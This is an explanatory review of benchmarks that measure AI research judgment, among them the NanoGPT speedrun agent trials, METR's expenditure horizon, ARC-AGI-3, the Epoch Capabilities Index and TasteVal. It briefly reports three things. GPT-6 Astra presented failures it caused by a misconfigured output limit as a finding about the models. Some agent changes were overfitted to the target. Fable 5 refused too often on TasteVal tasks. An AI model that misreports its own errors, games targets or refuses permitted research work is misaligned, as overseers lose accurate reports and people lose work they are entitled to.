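AI agents were slow to contribute. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that leading models struggled to reproduce known improvements even with detailed hints. By March 2026, four records credited an AI agent alongside a person. *Aster* (2026) reports speedups of 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6% for three of them. In the fourth, an agent noticed that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months. In June, the company Recursive used an AI system to cut the record by about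 3%, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds (Wang, 2026).

A newer track fixes the model and data. Contestants try to reach the same error in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes. They can change only the optimizer, the starting values of the parameters, and related settings and schedules.

### Two experiments with autonomous agents

Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, describes a two-week trial on the speedrun's optimizer track in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 hours of chip time. The best public record at the start was 3,225 steps, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*. Opus reached 2,930, beating the human record, which had by then fallen to 2,990.

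But the agents had a lot of help. They could read other contestants' submissions, and Opus built its best entry around an optimizer from one of them. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent could improve on the baseline. Staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to see what the agents were doing. The agents made basic mistakes in choosing experiments. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the model's weights, and so may have rejected good ideas.

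In August, Prime Intellect cut off the internet and ran a much larger experiment, with 153 runs of 18 models. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* explains that the agents started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps and knew only that a better method existed. The human record was 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from fixed random starting points, and the average error had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. These are some of the results in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*:

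| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Share of human improvement | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6 Astra took part.

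The figure of about 82% for Fable 5 is correct as arithmetic:

$$\frac{3290-2726}{3290-2600}=\frac{564}{690}=81.7\%.$$

The 82% share depends only slightly on the baseline. The contest's own leaderboard lists the same baseline at 3,250 steps, which would make the share 80.6%. The human record of 2,600 steps is less certain, because the contest had not yet accepted that submission. AI may also have contributed to it, since Opus 4.7 held the record in May. And covering 82% of the steps probably takes much less than 82% of the work, because later improvements tend to be harder to find.

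The ranking of models is fairly noisy too. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising. Two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, whereas Fable 5 and Opus 5 were only 35 apart. Fable 5 then ran for another week and gained 284 more steps, slightly more than on its first day. Still, Fable 5 and Opus 5 beat the other models when Prime Intellect compared them at equal time, number of experiments or amount of generated text. The scaffold seems to matter less than the model, since *Prime Agent* (2026) found that the scaffold's effect on final records was small compared with the noise.

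Nearly all the models had similar ideas, but the better ones ran better experiments, which is the most relevant finding for research judgment. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or took a bug in their own code as proof that the idea was wrong. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments, removed components that had stopped helping and retested old failures after the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that each made things worse alone but helped together. Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly inflated estimate of the random variation between runs, and in 62 of about 100 attempts the agents measured it themselves. These attempts were concentrated among the best results.

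So the speedrun does test experimental judgment, but it produced much less evidence of originality. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect could not tell whether that was a limit of the models or of the contest.

### How much would the same progress cost with people?

Counting steps ignores what the agents spent to save them. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human make equal progress on the same problem. With less money the agent is better value, and with more money the human is. If $s_A(x)$ and $s_H(x)$ are the scores that the agent and the human reach after spending $x$ dollars, the horizon in the more formal definition by METR (2026) is

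$$\sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\},$$

the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well. Unlike the time horizon, it uses the whole range of scores instead of a pass mark, and it can include the cost of experiments.

METR first had to estimate the cost of human progress. Two leading contributors to the main track estimated that six of their records, together worth a 9.8% speedup, had taken 142 hours. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates of the effort behind other records and arrived at about 16 hours per 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The true cost may be a lot higher, because METR left out the roughly 500 hours of thinking and discussion that one contributor reported over 18 records, or 28 hours per record.

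METR then started six models from record 78, at 85.56 seconds, and gave each up to $10,000 and five days. Afterwards it reran the agents' solutions many times, because an agent that tests hundreds of variants will find some that look faster by chance. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. Opus 4.8 achieved a real speedup of about 1.5%, for a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 about 1%, for a horizon of $2,300. METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 worth of labor into the contest. It concluded that autonomous agents had so far had little effect on progress in NanoGPT. The Decoder pointed out that the study does not include Fable 5, Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

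The dollar figures are very sensitive to the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | $1,000 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of Opus 4.8 | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| Horizon of GPT-5.5 | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

Assuming that human work costs ten times as much makes Opus 4.8's horizon 120 times as long. The order of the two models also changes at the lowest assumed cost. The measured speedups of 1% to 1.5% don't depend on this assumption, so they are better evidence than the horizons.

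The agents' spending also suggests weak judgment. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of most agents' costs. The two human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". Part of the difference arose because METR gave the agents constant access to 32 chips, so they had little reason to economize.

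METR also asked the contest's maintainer to review the agents' changes. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer thought the best idea came from GPT-5.5, which had timed the steps of training and reorganized how the program loads data. The maintainer rejected changes that were too closely fitted to the target, such as freezing part of the model once the error was within 0.001 of the target. Overall, the maintainer called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it less useful for other models.

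If agents outperform people at every budget, they will no longer have a finite expenditure horizon. METR suggests instead using the ratio of what agents and people spend to reach the same score, which is much like the compute multiplier in *TasteVal*.

### Why an agent can't double its progress by running twice

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, use an analogy to explain why an agent that can find $3,000 worth of improvements may not find a hundred times as much if it is run a hundred times. A person and a robot are picking apples from the same tree. The robot is faster but can reach only the lower branches, so once it has cleared them, more robots of the same height don't help.

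Let $\lambda$ be the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach. People spend $x_H$ and find improvements at rate $r_H$, while agents spend $x_A$ and find them at rate $r_A$. The share left to find is

$$e^{-r_H x_H}\,\big[(1-\lambda)+\lambda\, e^{-r_A x_A}\big].$$

Inside the brackets, $1-\lambda$ stands for the high apples, which only people can pick, and the other term for the low ones, which agents can pick too. Human work shrinks both. As an illustration, suppose that agents can reach 40% of the improvements and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do, with $r_A = 1$ and $r_H = 0.1$ per $1,000:

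| Budget | $1,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by agents alone | 25% | 35% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Found by people alone | 10% | 18% | 39% | 63% | 86% |

The expenditure horizon is about $5,100. But the best policy is to switch from agents to people after spending about $1,800, because each further dollar then achieves more when spent on people.

The model helps reconcile METR's results with Prime Intellect's. Opus 4.8 cut the number of steps by 8.3% on the optimizer track but cut training time by only about 1.5% on the main track. Prime Intellect's agents started from a simple baseline, with many easy improvements left. METR's started after 78 records, some of which other agents had helped set. The starting point also affects results on *NanoGPT-Bench*, where agents recovered only 9.3% of human progress and spent most of their compute tuning settings.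 The AI models, budgets and tasks also differ, so the starting point may not be the whole explanation.

The model implies that each new generation of agents produces a one-time jump instead of permanently faster progress. Progress becomes self-sustaining only if the improvements that agents find let the next generation reach enough additional improvements. Cunningham and Shetty are unsure how far agents could reach in March 2026, giving about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another.

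The model also leaves out much of research judgment. It assumes that finding one improvement doesn't help find the next, though Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that people can direct their search. Fable 5 evidently directed its search too, using earlier failures to choose new combinations. Calling agents' discoveries low-hanging fruit doesn't explain why agents miss other improvements, because "low" just means whatever agents can do.

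### Can small improvements replace new ideas?

An agent could be good at optimization contests without being able to invent anything. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had an agent try to improve a similar training program. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days. According to Cunningham and Shetty, about 20 of the changes helped, and together cut the training time by around 11%. These changes included new values for the optimizer's constants and even a different random seed. Success at this kind of tuning is weak evidence that the agent could have proposed a better optimizer.

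Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replies that AI may not need radical ideas to automate its own development. He thinks inventions like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare, and that most progress comes from making systems larger, finding what breaks and fixing it.

The speedrun's history gives this reply a good deal of support. METR's April 2026 analysis sorted the 77 records by how non-obvious their ideas were. Shallow changes include tuning a setting or switching to a newer library, and moderate ones adapt a known technique with some expertise. Together, these two kinds of change produced about a 21-fold speedup. Deeper ideas multiplied that by only about 1.5, for a total of 31-fold. METR found that the four AI-assisted records were all shallow or moderate, but so were most of the recent human ones. Four records therefore can't show that agents are less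 original than people.

But a change that is simple for the contestant may depend on difficult work by somebody else. One record gained 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a new software library that took considerable skill to build. Ideas imported from elsewhere account for a 6.7-fold speedup, mostly among the early records. Once contestants had caught up with published research, they had to invent more. Only one of the first 20 records came from an original idea, compared with a third of the later ones. METR's rough estimates suggest that an original idea takes about eight times as much work per 1% speedup as an imported one. If AI did all AI research, it would also have to produce the ideas that contestants now import.

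The contest also undervalues deep ideas. The Muon optimizer, which Jordan's contest produced in October 2024, cut training time by 21%, less than the 30% from switching libraries. Yet Muon made many later small improvements possible, and Prime Intellect's agents spent much of their time modifying it. Developers have since used it to train far larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. The contest uses a 124-million-parameter model, so it gives no credit for benefits that appear at larger scales. METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues that found the largest efficiency gains in AI came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale.

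Clark's argument is therefore most convincing where experiments are cheap and many known techniques are still untried. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and scaffolds, which they can test quickly, and worse at improving pretraining, the initial training of large models on huge amounts of text. A speedrun attempt takes less than two minutes. Testing a change to pretraining at a leading AI company may cost millions of dollars in computing, METR notes, so an agent there couldn't test 700 changes and keep the best 20.

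## Reasoning puzzles and general capability scores: ARC-AGI and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The newest version of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, uses small computer games that come without instructions, and it discourages trial and error by counting every move. The games don't involve AI research, but players have to guess the rules and test their guesses in few moves, a skill that also matters in choosing experiments. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is much broader, because it draws on dozens of benchmarks. If either measure tracked research judgment, forecasters might not need a separate test of it.

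### Intelligence as efficient learning

ARC-AGI grew out of François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce almost any skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account a system's prior knowledge, its experience and how much new tasks differ from old ones. By this definition, if two programs play a game equally well, the one that needed less practice and less prior knowledge is more intelligent.

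An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. Every puzzle has its own rule, so answers to earlier puzzles don't help, and the rules require only basic ideas about objects and geometry.

In a simple made-up example, every grid is black with a few coloured bars. In the first pair, the input has a blue bar of three cells above a red bar of two, and only the blue bar remains in the output. The rule might be to delete red, keep the top bar, delete bars of two cells or keep the longest bar. In the second pair, a green bar of two cells is above a red bar of four, and only the red bar remains. That rules out deleting red and keeping the top bar. The third input has bars of three, four and five cells, and only the bar of five remains, so the rule can't be to delete bars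 of two. The solver should therefore keep only the longest bar in the test grid.

AI systems did poorly on these puzzles for years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20%, and the best score in a 2024 contest was 53.5%. Models that reason at length before answering then made rapid progress, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder set in 2025. But the foundation thinks leading models have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the colours that ARC assigns to numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

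### Games without instructions

The foundation responded with a different kind of test. Its launch report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games, most of them private, played on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player must work out what the keys do and what counts as winning, without instructions. The game changes only when the player moves, so speed doesn't matter. Each game's first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

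The foundation paid ten members of the public to try each game and kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

The score depends on the number of actions. Let $h_l$ be the human baseline for level *l*, which is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it, and let $a_l$ be the number the agent took. The agent's score for the level is

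$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,$$

and an unfinished level scores zero. The cap stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (This formula would allow 132% on a level, whereas the report's text gives a maximum of 115%.) Later levels count for more. If a game has *n* levels and the agent completes the first *k*, its score for the game is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

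The first term prevents very efficient play on early levels from making up for later failures. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Suppose people need 20 actions for each level of a five-level game. An agent takes 20 actions on each of the first two levels and 40 on each of the next two, then fails the last. Its level scores are 100%, 100%, 25%, 25% and 0%, and its score for the game is

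$$\frac{1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 + 0}{15} \approx 32\%.$$

Squaring the ratio $h_l/a_l$ increases the penalty for brute-force search. In a 2025 preview contest, the winning program scored 12.58% by learning which actions changed the screen and searching widely among them, with little understanding of the games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking does not lower the score. *TasteVal* doesn't penalize thinking either, and its compute multiplier has the same form as $h_l/a_l$, with compute in place of actions.

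The squaring also makes low scores hard to interpret. An agent that finished every level but took three and a half times as many actions as people would score about 8%, while one that matched people on the first of five levels and failed the rest would score about 7%.

### From under 1% to 79% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The scores in between come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

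| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

Fable 5 had no published score when GPT-6 Astra came out, as the programmer Simon Willison noted.

The two setups differ in what they keep from the model's earlier turns. In July, OpenAI investigated why a model that had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics did so badly at simple games. The standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

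OpenAI then kept the model's reasoning and had the model summarize old material instead of losing it, as OpenAI does in its own products. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%, so a score of 100% is well above ordinary human play.

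ARC Prize now reports results for both setups. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort with the adapted setup, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard one. The model could evidently learn the games, and most of its remaining difficulty came from having to preserve what it had learned in short notes.

ARC Prize defends the standard setup on the grounds that it treats every company's model alike and that a truly general AI should be able to manage its own notes. Its year-end report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), had already listed memory among the abilities the games would require. The standard scores, 79% for Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, are therefore the fair ones for comparing the two models. The adapted score is better evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do in practice, but comparing its 100% with Fable 5.2's 79% would be misleading. OpenAI's launch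 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with the adapted score of 99.9% when it describes the benchmark as saturated.

The adapted setup also differs from a scaffold designed for particular games. In one of the foundation's early tests, a scaffold from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. The foundation took the first result as evidence that the model could see the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition: Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3* disputes this. Poor perception of the grids and lost notes would both reveal little about a model's research judgment, so the scores below 1% were never good evidence that models lacked it.

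### How far the games resemble research

High scores are more informative. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in efficiency even after AI could finish the games. (The lead remains in cost. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, while a human tester received about $13 before bonuses.)

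Some of what Astra did looks a lot like good experimental practice. In a separate test that let it write code, Astra played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It built a program to find routes, added the rules of combat, modelled the patrols and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

But the games give much better feedback than research does. They have no randomness, so a player can learn what a key does by pressing it once. In the NanoGPT speedrun, Prime Intellect's agents had to train a model eight times to show that a small gain wasn't luck. A player also knows that a level has a solution and can tell at once when it is finished. A researcher may spend months on a question that has no useful answer, or get a result that two theories explain equally well. ARC Prize says that the benchmark does not represent the "complexity and open-endedness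 of the real world".

The launch report lists goal-setting as one of the abilities tested. In the games, this means working out which goal the designer had in mind. It differs from problem selection because the player never has to decide whether a game is worth playing.

The launch report also argues that reasoning models can automate work when they have enough knowledge of the field and the field provides an exact check on correctness. The games provide that check but require little knowledge. In AI research, models have read most of the published literature but often have no exact way to check a conclusion. So even a perfect score on the games wouldn't show that models can work without exact feedback.

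*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more generally that Chollet's approach may define intelligence so narrowly that the benchmark measures aptitude for one type of puzzle. Private games prevent models from memorizing answers, but a company could train a model on thousands of invented games of the same type. The model's score would then overstate how well it learns unfamiliar things.

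None of these works links puzzle scores to research performance. The foundation compared models with members of the public, not with researchers, so the benchmark's predictive validity for research is unknown. The speedrun allows a very rough comparison, because three of the models that Prime Intellect tested also have scores on ARC-AGI-3:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Share of human improvement in the speedrun |
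|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 8.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 35.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored five times as high as Opus 4.8 on the games, but the two did about equally well in the speedrun, given the differences between runs. This can't settle whether the two abilities are correlated, because there are only three models and the game scores depend so much on memory.

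### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

Any single benchmark has peculiarities like these, and averaging over many should reduce their effect. The difficulty is that developers test different models on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI, sets out the method behind the ECI, which estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. In its basic form, the predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

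$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores.

Suppose model X has taken only an easy benchmark and model Y only a hard one, and each scored 50%. Model Z took both and scored 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, Z's capability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and two units below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore four units harder, and Y is four units more capable than X, even though X and Y never took the same benchmark.

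The ECI's units have no natural size, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. METR's horizons refer to hours of human work, whereas the ECI treats a benchmark as hard only because models do badly on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of its intervals, so a gain of 15 points need not mean the same thing at different levels. A change in the index's scale could therefore account for part of the acceleration in *TasteVal*'s compute multiplier.

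A single score also hides differences between models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162, but on software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164. The estimates can also change. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166 and GPT-6 Astra in a tie for first place with Claude Opus 5.5.

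### Do benchmarks measure one ability?

A single index makes the most sense if the same models do well on everything. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extremes. In one, each benchmark measures a separate ability, and scores on different benchmarks are unrelated. In the other, one general factor explains everything the scores have in common.

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Benchmarks from different categories correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as those from the same category (0.79). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies, which found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73. In the second, by Ilić and Gignac, a general factor accounted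 for about 66% of the variation in scores.

More recent estimates are higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks to one factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the share at 90%, but with only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also reports a correlation of 0.04 between scores on a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, although that figure may rest on very few models.

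Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that, once the general factor is removed, the main remaining pattern in the scores is whatever sets Anthropic's Claude models apart.

These correlations partly reflect improvement over time. Suppose two abilities both improve by 10 points a year but are unrelated among models released at the same time, with each having a standard deviation of 3 points among those models. The correlation between them would be about 0.9 across models released evenly over three years, but only about 0.2 across models released evenly over six months. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about benchmarks that cover long periods.

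Most tasks in the studies also have answers that a program can check. Research judgment might depend on the same general ability, but correlations among such tasks can't show that it does. The relationship between the ECI and *TasteVal*'s compute multiplier is more direct evidence, at least for experimental judgment.

### The top models on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has also tested whether a high score on its index means a model can do its staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics, drafting short articles and planning research. They graded the results against the standards they would apply to an employee. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

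The models may have met the easier requirements, so this figure does not mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job. According to Hong and colleagues, all of this work would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it. They had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try.

The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, and 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

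The wrong limit could have been an implementation error, but the conclusion was a failure of experimental judgment. The same model had mastered almost every ARC-AGI-3 game with the adapted setup. In a game, a wrong idea about the rules soon leads to a move that doesn't work. In the pilot experiment, the missing answers looked like data, so GPT-6 Astra had to check its own setup even though nothing in the results indicated a mistake.

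In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round with six models, including the two at the top of the ECI. None met the employee standard. The tasks come from one small organization, Epoch AI. They also mix judgment with design, writing and coding, so we can't tell from the result how much of the shortfall comes from poor judgment. It does show that models with the leading general scores can still produce work that an employer would send back.

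## TasteVal: choosing experiments when the problem is given

When Epoch AI graded models on its own work, the same model chose the experiments, wrote the code and drew the conclusions, so a bad result could come from any of these steps. *TasteVal* gives the coding to a separate agent, as in the sample data project. Jaffe and Sherburn call this agent the Coder and the model under test the Researcher. The Researcher can only describe experiments in words and read reports of what happened. Every Researcher, including the human experts, uses the same Coder, so differences in score should mostly reflect experimental judgment.

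### How a run works

The Coder is Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. It is not told whether a person or a model wrote the description it follows. Its report gives the measurements and any bugs it fixed, and a monitoring model sends back any report that interprets the results or suggests what to try next. The Researcher never sees the code. During an experiment, it can watch the training curves, cancel the run or ask another model, the Liaison, about the Coder's progress. People used the Liaison far more than the models did. All 24 experts asked it questions, with a median of 28 each, while 31% of model runs asked none.

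Each run has a budget of 40 hours on one H100 and a wall-clock limit of 120 hours. The Researcher runs one experiment at a time and must use the whole GPU budget. After each submission it sees a score on validation data, but its final result depends on a hidden score on separate test data. If the Researcher tries many variants and picks the one with the highest validation score, part of the apparent gain will tend to be luck and won't carry over to the test data.

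Jaffe and Sherburn wrote all eight tasks themselves. They had agents attempt each one to expose technical faults, then had a person try to cheat the scoring program before solving the task properly. They recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and took the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline, which is a higher standard than an average expert's result. But two or three people per task is a small sample, and their results varied a lot, so another group might have produced quite a different baseline.

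The experts may also have been at a disadvantage, because few researchers are used to working entirely through written instructions. The model that reviews descriptions turned down an average of 5.6 proposals in each expert's run, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. Three-quarters of the experts' rejected proposals were turned down for missing detail. The experts learned quickly, and their rejection rate fell by 69% between the first 10 GPU hours and the last 10. Jaffe and Sherburn don't see the rejections as clear evidence of a handicap, because rejected proposals use no GPU time, but they do use up an expert's time and patience.

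The split could also hide judgment that a model would show if it could read its own code and logs. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs on all eight tasks. It scored almost the same as with a separate Coder, at about half the API cost, despite making roughly three times as many training runs. It was also slightly more likely to chase random variation in the validation score. The split seems to disadvantage a strong programmer only a little, but nobody ran the same comparison with the experts.

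### Two ways to compare a model with an expert

If an expert takes 40 GPU hours to reach their best score and a model reaches the same score in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. By Jaffe and Sherburn's definition, it has twice the expert's experimental taste. The multiplier doesn't depend on what the model does with its other 20 hours.

Many models never reach the expert's best score. In that case the comparison uses the model's own final score and counts how long the expert took to get that far. In general, let $s$ be the highest score that both reach, and let $C(s)$ be the GPU hours each needs to reach it. Then

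$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}.$$

OpenAI's o1, for example, has a multiplier of 0.07, meaning the experts needed about 7% of its budget, or less than three hours, to match o1's final result.

The second measure, the performance multiplier, ignores speed and compares final scores. It sets a naive solution at 0 and the expert's best at 1:

$$\text{performance multiplier} = \frac{s_{\text{model}} - s_{\text{naive}}}{s_{\text{expert}} - s_{\text{naive}}}.$$

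In the sample project with nine languages, lower error is better. If a naive selection of documents gave an error of 5.0, the expert 4.0 and the model 3.9, the model would have closed 1.1 of a gap of 1.0, and its performance multiplier would be 1.1. (These errors are invented.)

Direct comparison with the experts works badly for models far above or below them. If a very weak model never matches the expert's first submission, the data can't show how far behind it is. A very strong model passes the expert's best score early, and whatever it achieves later doesn't count. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with a reference close to its level: GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5. They link the references using models that can be compared with two of them. If a new model needed two-thirds of the compute that Opus 5 did, and the linking models implied that Opus 5 was 1.4 times as efficient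 as the experts, the new model would score 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1.

The reference for Opus 5.5 is Opus 5, so its result is partly indirect. The links in the chain are also imprecise, because the ratio between two references varies up to ninefold from task to task. But the recent trend is much the same when every model is compared directly with the experts.

### Opus 5.5 beats the experts

Jaffe and Sherburn evaluated 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six runs per task for most of them. These are some of the results, at the highest reasoning settings they used:

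| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Human experts (best per task) | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
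| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Fable 5 is missing because it refused too often on most of the tasks.

Of the models in the table, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. The intervals are wide mainly because a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude from one task to another. A different set of eight tasks might have changed every number considerably. But because all the models attempt the same tasks, their scores would probably have moved in the same direction, so the ranking is more reliable than the overlapping intervals suggest. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's score.

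The ranking of the models also hardly changed when every run was cut off at 10 GPU hours, and Opus 5.5 still had a multiplier of at least 2.

From GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about 85-fold. It doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months afterwards. To test whether the pace had really changed, Jaffe and Sherburn compared a single trend line with a pair of lines, trying a break at each possible release date. The best single line accounted for 82% of the variation. The best pair accounted for 96%, with the break at the release of GPT-5.2 on December 11. In simulations with no real change of pace, a break this clear appeared less than once in a thousand tries.

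The date of the break is much less certain. In resamples of the tasks and runs, it fell at GPT-5.2 48% of the time and usually at a nearby release otherwise. The earlier doubling time is also poorly known, with an interval of 6.6 to 54 months, compared with 1.7 to 5 months for the recent one. Leaving out the two newest models lengthens the recent doubling time only slightly but somewhat weakens the evidence for a break.

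### Why only one of the measures accelerated

The performance multiplier doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant break. The same models on the same tasks improved steadily on this measure but sped up sharply on the other, probably because experts make most of their progress early. The first few hours of GPU time bring large gains, and later gains take much longer.

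Suppose an expert gains 0.15 on the performance scale every time the compute spent doubles, and finishes at 1.00 after 40 hours. If three models of successive generations use all 40 hours to reach the final scores below, their compute multipliers follow from the expert's times:
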